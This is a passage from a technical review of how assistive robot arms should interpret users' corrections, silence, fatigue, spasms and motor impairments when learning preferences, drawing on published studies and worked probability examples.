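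The designer can then keep the mapping fixed while the robot learns θ, which also gives the user time to get used to the mapping. If the mapping changes overnight, the same input will produce a different movement, and the robot may interpret the user's next correction as a new preference. Storing the mapping's version with every correction would let the robot check whether an apparent change in preference began when the mapping changed.

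## Interpreting silence when correcting is tiring

A user may see that the arm is carrying a cup badly, know how to correct it, and still decide that it isn't worth the effort. The robot then receives no input, and many learning systems treat the uncorrected movement as one the user approved.

### Why robots treat silence as approval

Corrections are scarce and uncorrected movement is plentiful, so a robot that learns from both needs fewer corrections. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that when people could take over but choose not to, they show that the robot's actions are good enough. Jeon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an off switch, treating someone who leaves the robot running as having chosen its planned movement over a stop.

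Some evidence supports treating silence as approval. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 volunteers from a university community watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. On average, they pressed neither key 30% of the time. A program that learned from these ratings scored higher when it counted silence as approval, even if the researchers had told the volunteers that silence would mean disapproval. However, the moves in the videos were better than random, so marking every move as good also worked better than marking every move as bad. Counting silence as approval may have worked only because many of the moves were good.

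Other teachers use silence to disapprove. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual agent online with rewards and punishments. In 125 of 227 sessions, trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones. In only six sessions did they mostly punish incorrect actions and ignore correct ones, and in most of the rest they responded to both.

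Loftin and colleagues therefore model silence after correct and incorrect actions separately. Suppose a trainer misjudges 10% of actions, and stays silent after 10% of the actions they consider correct and 90% of those they consider incorrect. Silence then follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so it is evidence that the action was wrong. Their algorithms can estimate a trainer's habits during training. But users of an arm that accepts only corrections cannot approve a movement, so they all have to follow the pattern that was rare in these sessions.

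### When a correction isn't worth the effort

Suppose users tend to correct the arm when the harm they would prevent outweighs the effort cost, but don't always judge this perfectly. The probability that they stay silent could be

P(silent) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (harm − cost)))

Harm is how much worse the movement is than the one the user wants, and β is the user's reliability, as before. This formula is an illustration, not a published result. Korkmaz and Bıyık use a similar formula, with a constant for the effort of intervening. In their model, people also have to decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do.

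In the cup example, the arm is in up/down mode. The user can lower the cup with one sip, an effort of 0.2. Levelling it takes several mode switches, an effort of 1.5. Suppose either fault would cause a harm of 1, and β is 2.

| Correction | Effort cost | Silent if the motion is fine | Silent if the motion is bad | Odds in favour of "fine" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cup | 0.2 | 60% | 17% | 3.6 to 1 |
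| Level the cup | 1.5 | 95% | 73% | 1.3 to 1 |

If the robot starts out treating fine and faulty as equally likely, one uncorrected movement should raise the probability that the height is fine to 78%, but the probability that the tilt is fine to only 57%. The effort of correcting therefore depends on the control mode and the type of fault as well as on the user. The exact figures shouldn't be taken literally, because with these settings the user would, 40% of the time, correct a height that was already fine.

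Unlike silence, a correction is stronger evidence when it takes more effort, because users rarely make a tiring correction without a reason. A correction to the tilt, which is more tiring to make, favours "bad" over "fine" by 5.7 to 1, compared with 2.1 to 1 for a correction to the height.

A robot that underestimates the effort of correcting it can become more confident of the wrong answer as it collects more data. Suppose the user minds the tilt and corrects it in three of ten movements, about as often as the formula predicts. If the robot assumes an effort cost of 0.2, the seven silences outweigh the three corrections, and it puts the odds at about 800 to 1 that the tilt is fine. With the correct cost of 1.5, it is 97% sure that the user minds.

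Both calculations assume that the user decides separately whether to correct each movement. Someone who has given up on correcting the tilt will stay silent during every later movement, so the robot should not count each silence as new evidence.

A designer could use the formula to estimate the burden of making a correction, because a user should correct a fault half of the time when its harm equals that burden. For example, the arm could carry an empty cup at several heights above a line that the user is trying to keep it below. If the user corrects half of the movements that are 15 cm too high, correcting the height is about as bad for them as a 15 cm error. This test also takes effort, so it should be short, and the user should be able to stop at any time.

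### Fatigue can look like improvement

Fatigue makes the signal noisier and also increases the effort of correcting. If the effort of lowering the cup rises from 0.2 in the morning to 1.5 in the evening, the formula predicts that the user's chance of correcting a cup that is too high falls from 83% to 27%. A designer who measures progress by counting corrections would wrongly conclude that the arm had improved.

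*DQN-TAMER* simulates people who sometimes fail to respond to an action and who at some point leave and stop responding altogether. But a tired user's silence also depends on how serious the fault is. If a spill would cause a harm of 3, the user would still try to prevent it 95% of the time in the evening. The evening's corrections would then be mostly about serious faults, and the robot could wrongly conclude that the user had stopped caring about smaller ones.

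People may also stay silent because the robot is making progress. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's progress had usually stalled or reversed before people intervened, though its individual actions were about as good then as when they didn't intervene. Even a user who isn't tired may therefore not correct a robot that is moving a cup steadily towards the table at the wrong height.

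Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning method rewards the robot for actions people took during interventions. As interventions become less frequent, these rewards have less influence on what the robot learns. This makes sense if the robot needs less help, but if the user is just tired, their corrections lose influence too soon.

### People correct good and bad robots differently

People's willingness to correct a robot also depends on what they expect from it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people from a university community supervised a seven-joint Kinova arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They pushed the arm when they thought it needed correcting.

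Half of the participants supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts without help, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. Within each half, one group of ten saw the arm take a direct path, another saw it exaggerate its path to reveal its goal early (legible motion), and a third saw it head first towards the wrong goal. Participants believed that the robot was learning and that their pay depended on its success, but neither was true.

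| Measure | Robot that mostly succeeded | Robot that mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Time before a correction, direct path | 13.5 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Time before a correction, legible path | 13.6 seconds | 14.8 seconds |

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the better robot and correct it later and less often. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against fatigue as another possible explanation, even though the worse robot needed three times as many corrections.

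Legible motion had no significant effect on how often people missed corrections or made unnecessary ones. People who put more effort into a correction tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.18 and only 0.01 when the worse robot moved legibly. A robot would therefore learn little by treating harder pushes as more precise.

In this study, silence was strong evidence that the robot was acting correctly. With the better robot, people were 32 times as likely to leave a success uncorrected as a failure, and with the worse one they were nine times as likely. Given each robot's success rate, this implies that about 1% of the better robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 26% of the worse robot's.

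Wang and colleagues instead report 7.1% and 4.1%, and advise designers to be more cautious about silence when a robot is highly competent. Those two figures don't fit their other results, which support the opposite advice. Caution about silence matters most while a robot still fails often, as it will early in learning.

All participants had to be able to stand for up to an hour, so correcting the arm was probably much less tiring for them than it would be for most users of assistive arms. If users were only 1.3 times as likely to leave a success uncorrected as a failure, as with the tilted cup, 20% of the better robot's uncorrected attempts would be failures. That is only slightly lower than its overall failure rate of 25%, so the robot would learn almost nothing from silence.

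### Choosing between a correction and a stop

Users can often object in more than one way, such as correcting the path, stopping the arm or telling it what they want. Jeon and colleagues call the choice among these a meta-choice and treat it as evidence too. In their model, a person first chooses a type of feedback and then a specific input of that type, and each step has its own rationality coefficient.

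In one simulation, a robot crossed a grid with lava in it, and a person could correct its path or switch it off. When every possible correction led through the lava, the person usually switched the robot off. If the robot considered why the person hadn't corrected it, it became more certain that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the robot learned that reaching the goal was important.

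When simulated people chose their type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed they chose carefully behaved much worse than one that ignored the choice. Misjudging how carefully people chose did little harm when they did choose carefully. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly.

A person with limited motor control may choose carefully, but for a reason missing from the robot's model. Suppose correcting the cup's tilt is worth 1 to the user and stopping the arm is worth 0.5. With β at 2, a model that ignores effort predicts that the user will choose the stop 27% of the time. But if effort lowers those values by 1.5 for the correction and 0.2 for the stop, the user will choose the stop 83% of the time. The robot could then infer that no correction would have helped, when the user only wanted to avoid the effort of switching modes. Jeon and colleagues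 note that their model could include the person's effort, but their experiments leave it out.

### Asking when the answer is worth the effort

A robot that can't interpret silence can ask the user a question, and answering may take less effort than making a correction. After one uncorrected movement in the earlier example, there is a 43% chance that the user minds the tilt, so leaving it unchanged has an expected harm of 0.43 in the next movement. If the user can answer yes or no with one breath, and that effort counts as 0.3 on the same scale, the question is worth asking. The expected harm from the height is only 0.22 per movement, so asking about it is worthwhile only if the answer will apply to at least two movements.

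Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, use a similar rule for a robot that feeds people. The robot can pick up a piece of food in six ways, or ask the user which to use. It asks if

(optimistic estimate for second-best way) − (pessimistic estimate for best way) > w × predicted workload

The estimates are probabilities of success, and w sets how much the workload counts. Suppose the robot estimates that its best option has a 70% chance of working, give or take 20 percentage points, and that the next best has a 60% chance, give or take 28. The top of the second range is 0.88 and the bottom of the first is 0.50, a difference of 0.38. If w is 1, the robot asks when it predicts a workload of 0.36 but not when it predicts 0.40.

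Those two workloads are averages from an online study that Banerjee and colleagues ran to train their prediction model. The lower average is for 89 people without mobility limitations, and the higher is for 14 people with mobility limitations, including quadriplegia and cerebral palsy, together with three occupational therapists who restricted their own movement to simulate the effects of a stroke. For about an hour and a half, participants answered a robot's questions every minute or two, often while doing another task. They chose from a list, drew a box around a piece of food, or explained why the robot had failed.

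In simulations, this small difference in workload was enough to change the robot's behaviour considerably:

| Robot | Share of foods it asked about | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 29% |
| Asks selectively, using workload data from people with limitations and therapists | 33% | 34% |
| Asks selectively, using workload data from people without limitations | 87% | 67% |
| Always asks | 100% | 73% |

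A robot that tries to spare disabled users the effort of answering could serve them almost as badly as one that never asks. Some users would rather answer more questions and have the robot feed them without repeated failures. Banerjee and colleagues' evaluation includes a weight for how much a person values success over a low workload, and users should be able to set that weight themselves.

The researchers then tested the system with 18 people without mobility limitations, aged 19 to 31, and a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis. The selective robot mostly asked about banana, which is soft and hard to pick up. Its success was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it raised participants' workload 47% less than a robot that always asked. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported a low workload with every version, perhaps because they often ask for help in daily life.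 Participants answered by speaking, so the study doesn't show how tiring the questions would be for someone who answers through a straw.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that uses past interventions to predict when a person is likely to step in, and asks for help at those moments. It asks less often as it improves. But if the user had been too tired to correct the tilt, the robot would learn that they rarely intervene over tilt, and would not ask about it. An assistive arm should ask most about faults that are hard to correct, because the user's silence is least informative for those faults.

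### Comparisons, questionnaires and plain language

Users can also state their preferences before the arm starts a task. Choosing between two movements takes only one press of a switch, and the choice can be informative even if the user is unreliable. But watching the movements takes time and attention, and the robot may need many comparisons.

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared three ways of asking people for their preferences about a robot. The participants were ten adults with paralysis, with an average age of 45. Their conditions included spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it told them what it was doing.

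| Method | What the user does | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chooses settings for seven situations | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| Comparisons | Chooses between pairs of settings | 30-minute limit, with about 41 of 153 comparisons done |
| Plain language | Speaks or types comments on the video | 6 minutes 16 seconds |

Participants became very tired during the comparisons, which took about 44 seconds each, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Plain language required less effort than the comparisons by every measure. It also scored better than the questionnaire for mental and physical demand, but slightly worse for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the worse scores to one person who was still exhausted from the comparisons just beforehand.

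The test put comparisons at an unusual disadvantage because it included every possible pair. Finding a favourite among 18 settings by knockout takes only 17 comparisons, or about 12 minutes at the same speed. However, a knockout works only if preferences are consistent. Shankar and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a fast robot and a silent one, but finds a robot that is both fast and silent alarming.

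Their system uses a large language model to turn comments into rules. It first identifies the physical or psychological need behind each comment, using a framework from occupational therapy. Then it writes a default setting and any exceptions, such as keeping further away when approaching the user's side, and converts these into a decision tree for each setting. It repeats the process ten times, and a second language model picks the set of trees with the fewest structural errors.

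Participants mostly agreed with the resulting rules, and three occupational therapists judged them safe and faithful to what the participants had said. The study also shows that plain language is less tiring than exhaustive comparisons. But the researchers didn't run the rules on a robot or compare them with rules from the other two methods, so the study doesn't show that plain language leads to better robot behaviour.

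For the user with the coffee, saying "keep it low and level" would express both preferences at once, with no mode switches. Someone who can't speak clearly would lose most of this advantage. Participants' comments averaged 73 words, which would take more than half an hour to spell out with a switch at two words a minute. Shankar and colleagues tested only people who could speak or type, and they warn that speech recognition errors could lead to errors in the robot's rules. For someone who can't do either, a short questionnaire answered with a switch may be the least tiring option, although someone has to write new questions for every task.

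## Deciding whether a correction should change the robot at all

Some corrections should not change the robot's estimate of what the user wants. A spasm can push the arm down, or a user may lower the cup once because a cupboard door is open above it. A correction can also concern something the robot has no feature for, such as how close the cup comes to the user's face. With Losey and colleagues' update, any push that changes a known feature also changes that feature's weight, so the robot could learn something false in all three cases.

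### Checking whether a known feature explains a push

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds a check to this kind of update. Before the robot learns from a push, it estimates how well its features can explain the push. The paper calls this estimate situational confidence and expresses it with the rationality coefficient β. A low β usually means that the person chooses carelessly, but β can also be low when a careful person is correcting for something the robot's features leave out.

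Keeping a probability for every combination of θ and β would be too slow during a push, so the researchers estimate β first, using the person's effort. They assume that the person decides how the features should change and then looks for an easy push that changes them that way. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features, u*, and compares it with the actual push, u:

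β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

k is the number of joints the push can act on (seven for the arm they used), and λ is the effort penalty from the original method. Pushing straight towards the table is an efficient way to lower a cup, so β̂ is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low and the person probably wanted something else.

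The robot then converts β̂ into p, the probability that a known feature explains the push. To do this, it compares β̂ with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It makes a separate comparison for each feature, because people often change several features by accident. Finally, it multiplies the ordinary update by p:

θ_new = θ + α × p × (Φ_intended − Φ_planned)

The push that raised the weight on closeness by 0.2 in the earlier example would raise it by only 0.04 if p were 0.2. In the full method, p also depends on how well the change in features fits the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

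### What the check prevented

Bobu and colleagues first collected corrections from 12 people, asking each to push a Jaco arm once per movement to change the cup's height, angle or distance from the person. The robot did not learn during these sessions, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what β̂ would have been for robots with different sets of features.

β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting. When it didn't, most values were close to zero. These unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot without the check would have learned from them.

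In a second study, 12 people aged 18 to 30 from the campus community corrected an arm that was learning as it moved. The cup was too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Bobu and colleagues reported no motor impairments in either study.

When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the check and the weights shifted less during learning, but neither measure differed significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the check, though they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

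The check therefore limits the damage from an unexplained correction, but the robot doesn't learn the missing preference. Someone who wants the cup upright would still have to level it during every movement.

It can also fail when features are correlated. Bobu and colleagues showed this with demonstrations rather than corrections. They asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some people's paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop. A user who lowers the cup to keep it away from their face could cause the same mistake, because this also brings the cup closer to the table.

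The opposite error occurred when people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. The robot measured closeness over the whole path, so a path scored best if it lowered the cup to the table immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot's estimate treated their sensible movements as imprecise. A low β̂ can therefore mean that the designer has defined a feature differently from how people think about it.

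### The same wish with a shaky arm

Comparing effort creates a problem for people with motor impairments. Bobu and colleagues did not test this, so the examples below apply their formula to hypothetical users.

Suppose two users want the cup lower, λ is 1, and the most efficient push has a size of 2. The first user pushes almost straight down, with a size of 2.1. The second has a tremor that adds sideways force, so their push has a size of 3 but lowers the cup just as far.

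- Steady user: β̂ = 7 / (2 × (4.41 − 4)) = 8.5
- Shaky user: β̂ = 7 / (2 × (9 − 4)) = 0.7

Both users want the same thing, but the robot would learn readily from the first and could mistake the second's tremor for a preference it has no feature to represent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

The result also depends on strength, because the formula squares the size of each push. Suppose a third user is as shaky as the second but has a quarter of the strength, so the efficient push has a size of 0.5 and the actual push 0.75. Then β̂ is 11.2, higher than for the steady user. A robot calibrated on able-bodied people might learn too little from a strong user with a tremor and too much from a weak one.

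Refitting the comparison data for each user would solve part of the problem. The user would correct some faults that the robot has features for and some that it doesn't, which would show their typical β̂ values. If a user's deliberate pushes usually give a β̂ of 0.7, that value would no longer suggest a missing feature. Refitting would also account for the user's strength, as long as it stayed the same.

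However, refitting can't recover information that the tremor has hidden. Suppose that explained pushes give a low β̂ 20% of the time for a steady user and 60% of the time for a shaky one. Unexplained pushes give a low β̂ 90% and 80% of the time. If both kinds of push are equally likely, the probability that a known feature explains the push is:

| User | After a low β̂ | After a high β̂ |
|---|---|---|
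| Steady | 18% | 89% |
| Shaky | 43% | 67% |

For the shaky user, the robot would learn at roughly half speed from almost everything, whether or not it had the right feature.

Refitting can't solve spasms either, because β̂ measures whether a push was efficient, not whether it was deliberate. A spasm that pulls the cup straight towards the user's body brings it closer efficiently, so the robot would treat it as well explained.

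If the user has a tremor, averaging the force over the whole push before calculating β̂ may help, because most of the user's sideways force would cancel out.

### Finding a missing feature without measuring force

β̂ is almost useless for someone who steers with a sip-and-puff straw. If the robot treats each soft sip as a push of fixed strength, the same sip in the same arm position always gives the same β̂, whatever the user wanted. If the robot compares the sip only with other inputs the straw allows, there may be no easier way to get the same result. The difference in effort is then zero, and β̂ is infinite.

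*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that uses people's choices instead of their effort. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. For each order, it also calculates which feature weights would best explain that order alone, and checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If the robot has all the relevant features, the two actions should almost always match. If they often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying.

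Suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's height but not for its tilt, and the user can raise, lower or level the cup. A positive weight on height makes raising the cup the best action, and a negative weight makes lowering it best, but no value of the weight makes levelling better than both. If the user levels the cup in four of ten corrections, the robot can explain only the other six, which is a clear sign that a feature is missing.

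This test works well despite some slips. If the straw records a sip as a puff, the robot receives a command to raise the cup instead of lowering it, which it can still explain. A mode error is more misleading because it can look like a deliberate change to the tilt. The designer should therefore account for how often the user normally makes mode errors before concluding that a feature is missing.

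In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot with a ten-order trial period did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing. The simulated people made random mistakes, and each decision was independent of the last, unlike the steps in carrying a cup.

Milli and colleagues also recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. In their simulations, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. But Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with many features can explain almost any single correction, including a wrong one. Extra features therefore make the robot less likely to ignore a real wish, but make its misunderstandings harder to notice.

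### Corrections that call for different responses

Besides learning from a correction or ignoring it, the robot can follow it once without learning from it, save it as evidence until it has more data, or ask the user about it. The best option depends on why the user made the correction.

| Reason for the input | Sign that reveals it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spasm or accidental contact | Sudden onset, or more force than the user can apply deliberately | Give way or pause, then resume without learning |
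| Wrong control mode | The user reverses the input, changes mode and repeats it | Obey, but learn only from the repeated input |
| Emergency stop | The user presses stop | Stop at once, hold as evidence and ask later |
| Undoing a slip | An opposite input follows soon after | Obey both inputs and learn from neither |
| One-off circumstance | Something unusual is nearby, and the correction doesn't recur elsewhere | Obey once and hold as evidence |
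| Wish outside the robot's features | Similar corrections recur that no weights can explain | Obey each time, then ask |
| Lasting preference | The same weights explain similar corrections in different situations | Update |

Some of these signs appear only after the correction. Suppose the user sips to lower the cup, but the arm is in wrist mode and the cup tips. The user puffs to level it, switches to up/down mode and sips again. The first sip looks like a deliberate tilt until the user reverses it. The robot should therefore obey each input immediately but wait until the movement is over before learning from any of them.

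Waiting also helps when users undo their own slips. A policy that imitates every correction could learn to dip the cup and raise it again where the slip happened. If the user lowers the cup 10 cm and raises it 10 cm a moment later, the robot should discard both inputs. If they raise it only 4 cm, they were probably adjusting the height, and the robot should learn from the net lowering of 6 cm.

An emergency stop shows that the user preferred stopping to continuing, but not why. The cup may have been too high, or someone may have walked in front of the arm. The robot should ask for the reason only after it has stopped, and it should never make the stop depend on a confidence check.

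A one-off correction may also be a compromise. Wang and Fitzgerald note that the corrected movement may be only an acceptable way to recover from the robot's current position.

### Recognising a spasm

Robots that work alongside people already need to distinguish deliberate pushes from collisions. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) describes a robot that follows a person's intentional push and moves away from accidental contact. Human Robot Collaboration LAB's *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (2025) classifies contacts from about 200 milliseconds of joint data. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 2 cm in that time, so the classification would be quick enough to keep an accidental contact out of the learning data.

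Many of these methods look for sudden changes. According to *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly*, researchers have identified collisions from how fast joint torque changes and from the frequencies in the signal. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* uses filters for different frequency ranges to separate the two kinds of contact.

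These cues could be misleading for users with motor impairments. A tremor adds rapid changes to a deliberate push, which may make the push look like a collision. A sustained spasm may look deliberate after its first moment. A designer would need examples from people with tremor and spasticity to find out how often these mistakes occur.

*Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to what an assistive arm needs. It describes a robot that places food inside the mouths of people who can't lean forward to take a bite. The robot uses camera and force data from the first 100 milliseconds of contact to distinguish four events: an accidental collision outside the mouth, a spasm, a bite, and the user guiding the utensil with their tongue. When the user bites, the robot withdraws the utensil. During a spasm or tongue guidance, it gives way to the force.

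The researchers trained the classifier on 3,072 contacts from six people without mobility limitations, so the spasms in the training data were imitations. The complete system then fed 13 care recipients with a range of medical conditions, who generally found it safe and comfortable.

The robot responds to spasms and tongue guidance in the same way, so confusing them does little immediate harm. Confusing them would matter much more if the robot learned from them, because only tongue guidance shows where the user wants the food. A classifier accurate enough for safe movement may therefore not be accurate enough to select training data.

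The input device can also help determine whether a correction should change the robot. Buchhold and Baumgartner (2017), in *A New Input Device for Spastics Based on Strain Gauge*, replaced the joystick on a powered wheelchair with a flat disc, because a hand can cramp around a stick but slides off a disc. The user calibrates the disc by moving it once in a circle, and within ten seconds the software has stored the greatest force they can apply in each direction.

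Buchhold and Baumgartner use these limits to give the user equal control in all directions. An assistive arm could also use them to detect spasms, since a force well above the user's deliberate maximum is probably involuntary. They found that a user's strength and range of movement keep changing, so the calibration would need repeating. The arm would also miss weaker spasms.

The timing of a correction may also help. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a model trained to predict when people would take hold of a robot and correct it, based on features of its motion such as progress and directness. Adding this timing information helped identify the person's goal early in the correction. A similar model could flag an input as suspicious when nothing about the arm's motion would normally prompt one. But it would need to account for the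 user's delay, and it could wrongly discount corrections about something it doesn't track.

### Keeping a correction as evidence

When the robot can't identify the reason for a correction, it can store the correction and wait to see whether the user makes a similar one. Suppose the user lowers the cup once, and this is equally likely to be a lasting preference or a one-off. Suppose also that they would lower it again on the next movement 80% of the time if the preference is lasting, and 10% of the time if it isn't. A second correction then raises the probability of a lasting preference from 50% to 89%, and no correction lowers it to 18%.

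When a user is tired, the absence of a second correction is much weaker evidence. If they would correct only 30% of the movements that bother them, a second correction still raises the probability to 75%, but no correction lowers it only to 44%. The robot should therefore wait longer before discarding a tired user's correction.

Recent systems for general robot manipulation show how to store corrections without learning from them immediately. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), the robot uses its neural network's internal uncertainty to decide when to stop and let a person correct it. *MoE-DAgger* excludes rejected attempts and retries from the training data but keeps them in the log, and it always retrains on the original data together with the corrections. An assistive arm could log suspected slips in the same way and return to them if the user repeats the correction.

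In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the robot applies what it learned from corrections only in situations that a learned gate recognises as similar to those where people intervened. The gate was active 8.5% of the time when the robot inserted a marker and 21.3% of the time when it stacked cups. With a gate like this, a user who lowers the cup under a shelf would change the robot's behaviour mainly near shelves, but a user who always wants the cup low would have to correct the robot in several places. The gate also misses some corrections. In marker-task data not used to train it, the gate identified only 17 of the 36 moments when people began a correction.

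Even a cautious robot will sometimes learn from a slip, so it needs a way to undo an update. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) describes a log for removing one user's corrections from a robot that several people teach. The log records who made each correction and when, what the robot would have done without it, the settings used for the update, and a copy of the policy from just before the update. Repeating the updates in order reproduces the current policy exactly.

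If a correction turned out to have been a spasm, the designer could restore the copy of the robot's policy saved before that correction and repeat the later updates without it. This may not remove every effect of the spasm, because when a user only nudges the robot, the recorded movement is partly the robot's own. With a correction strength of 0.3, for example, 70% of the movement comes from the robot. If the robot had already learned from the spasm, the recordings of later nudges would contain some of the same mistake.

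### Dismissing or obeying what the robot can't explain

Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses to low situational confidence in different settings. A robot that shares a task with a person might stop and ask for clarification. An assistive robot working close to someone might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task.

By contrast, Gopinath and colleagues' sip-and-puff system passes doubtful commands through. They describe the user as "maximally in control" and expect this to make people more satisfied with the system and more willing to accept it. Nejati Javaremi and Argall likewise present shared control as a way for users to keep authority while getting help when a task becomes too tiring.

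The disagreement arises partly because Bobu and colleagues mainly want to prevent false learning, while Gopinath and colleagues want to carry out the right command. It also matters less for someone who can push the arm. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the arm gave way under the person's hand, so even a push that taught the robot nothing could move the cup. A sip has no physical effect on the arm, so nothing happens if the robot dismisses it.

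Users would probably object to this. People interviewed for *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* wanted to be in control of robotic aids at all times and worried that fully autonomous robots might fail. In Buchhold and Baumgartner's survey, wheelchair users disliked assistance that interfered with their chosen route. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) argues that an assistive arm should primarily increase the user's self-determination, whereas robotics research usually aims to make robots more autonomous. In *A Machine Learning Approach To Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people preferred a way of working that gave them more control and demanded less of them, even though it was not the most efficient.

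However, obeying every input doesn't always give the user control. A user whose spasm tips hot coffee into their lap did not choose that movement. Milli and colleagues also prove that if a person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of that person can do better than one that always obeys.

That proof doesn't support dismissing unexplained corrections, because the robot's model is probably wrong in those cases. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model is missing features obeys less often than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. If a user keeps making a correction that the robot can't explain, the robot's plan is a poor reason to overrule them.

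Dismissal would also affect some users much more than others. In the earlier example, 20% of the steady user's explained pushes had a low β̂, compared with 60% of the shaky user's. A robot that dismissed every push with a low β̂ would ignore the shaky user three times as often, even about features it knew. It would also discard most of both users' corrections about anything the designer had not anticipated.

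The robot doesn't need to be equally sure before obeying and before learning. Suppose that ignoring a real objection causes a harm of 5, because the cup may spill, while obeying a slip causes a harm of 1, because the user has to move the cup back. The robot should obey if the probability that the correction was deliberate is above

1 / (1 + 5) = 17%

Learning from a slip might cause a harm of 4, since it spoils the next movement and the user has to undo it. Waiting for a second correction, when the first was deliberate, might cost the user 1.5 in extra effort. The robot should learn immediately only if the probability is above

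4 / (4 + 1.5) = 73%

Between 17% and 73%, the robot's best response is to obey the correction without learning from it. The exact limits depend on the task and the user, but the range will usually be wide when ignoring an objection could cause a spill and undoing a false lesson would take several breaths. A designer can therefore make obeying without learning the default for doubtful corrections.

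This rule still needs safety limits. If a doubtful command would move the cup towards the user's face or into an obstacle, the robot can pause instead of obeying. Pausing is also a reasonable response to a suspected spasm, because the user can repeat the input if they meant it.

The main drawback of the rule is that the user may have to make the same correction in every movement. The robot can limit this by asking the user after three similar unexplained corrections in ten movements. If slips cause such a correction in 5% of movements, they would trigger a question in about 1% of ten-movement periods. A user who minds the fault but has the energy to correct it only 30% of the time would trigger a question in 62% of such periods.

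## Checking with the user that the robot learned the right preference

A designer can check whether the robot's behaviour agrees with the corrections it learned from, but a robot can score higher on this check by copying mistakes. Suppose a user who wants the cup carried low gives ten corrections, and the control straw reverses two of them. A robot that memorises all ten scores 100%, while one that has correctly learned to carry the cup low scores only 80%.

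To tell a user's preference from a consistent motor error, the designer needs evidence from outside the corrections. Engineers usually guard against memorising by holding back some of the data and testing the system on it. This exposes random slips the robot has memorised, because they don't help it predict the held-back corrections. But if spasticity pulls the user's joystick to the left, the held-back corrections lean left too, and a robot that has mistaken the pull for a preference will predict them very well.

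### Assigned goals, later choices and undoing

In most experiments on learning from corrections, researchers tell people what to teach the robot, so they know the right answer. They can then compare either the weights or the behaviour, and the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose a user cares equally about a low cup and a level one, so both weights are 1. One path scores 1 for lowness and 0.3 for levelness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. The user prefers the second path, by 1.5 to 1.3. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, ranks two robots like this:

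| Learned weights (low, level) | Similarity to the user's weights | Path the robot chooses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.95 | Low but tipped | 0.2 |
| 1, 3 | 0.89 | Higher but level | 0 |

The robot with the more accurate weights behaves worse. Regret is therefore the better measure of how well the robot serves the user in this task, although the second robot's excessive weight on levelness could cause problems in another task.

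Assigned goals are also useful for testing one person's setup. If a user is asked to teach the arm to stay below a line on the wall and it learns something else, there is no reason to trust that it will correctly learn a preference nobody can check. Success shows only that the user's inputs can convey a goal.

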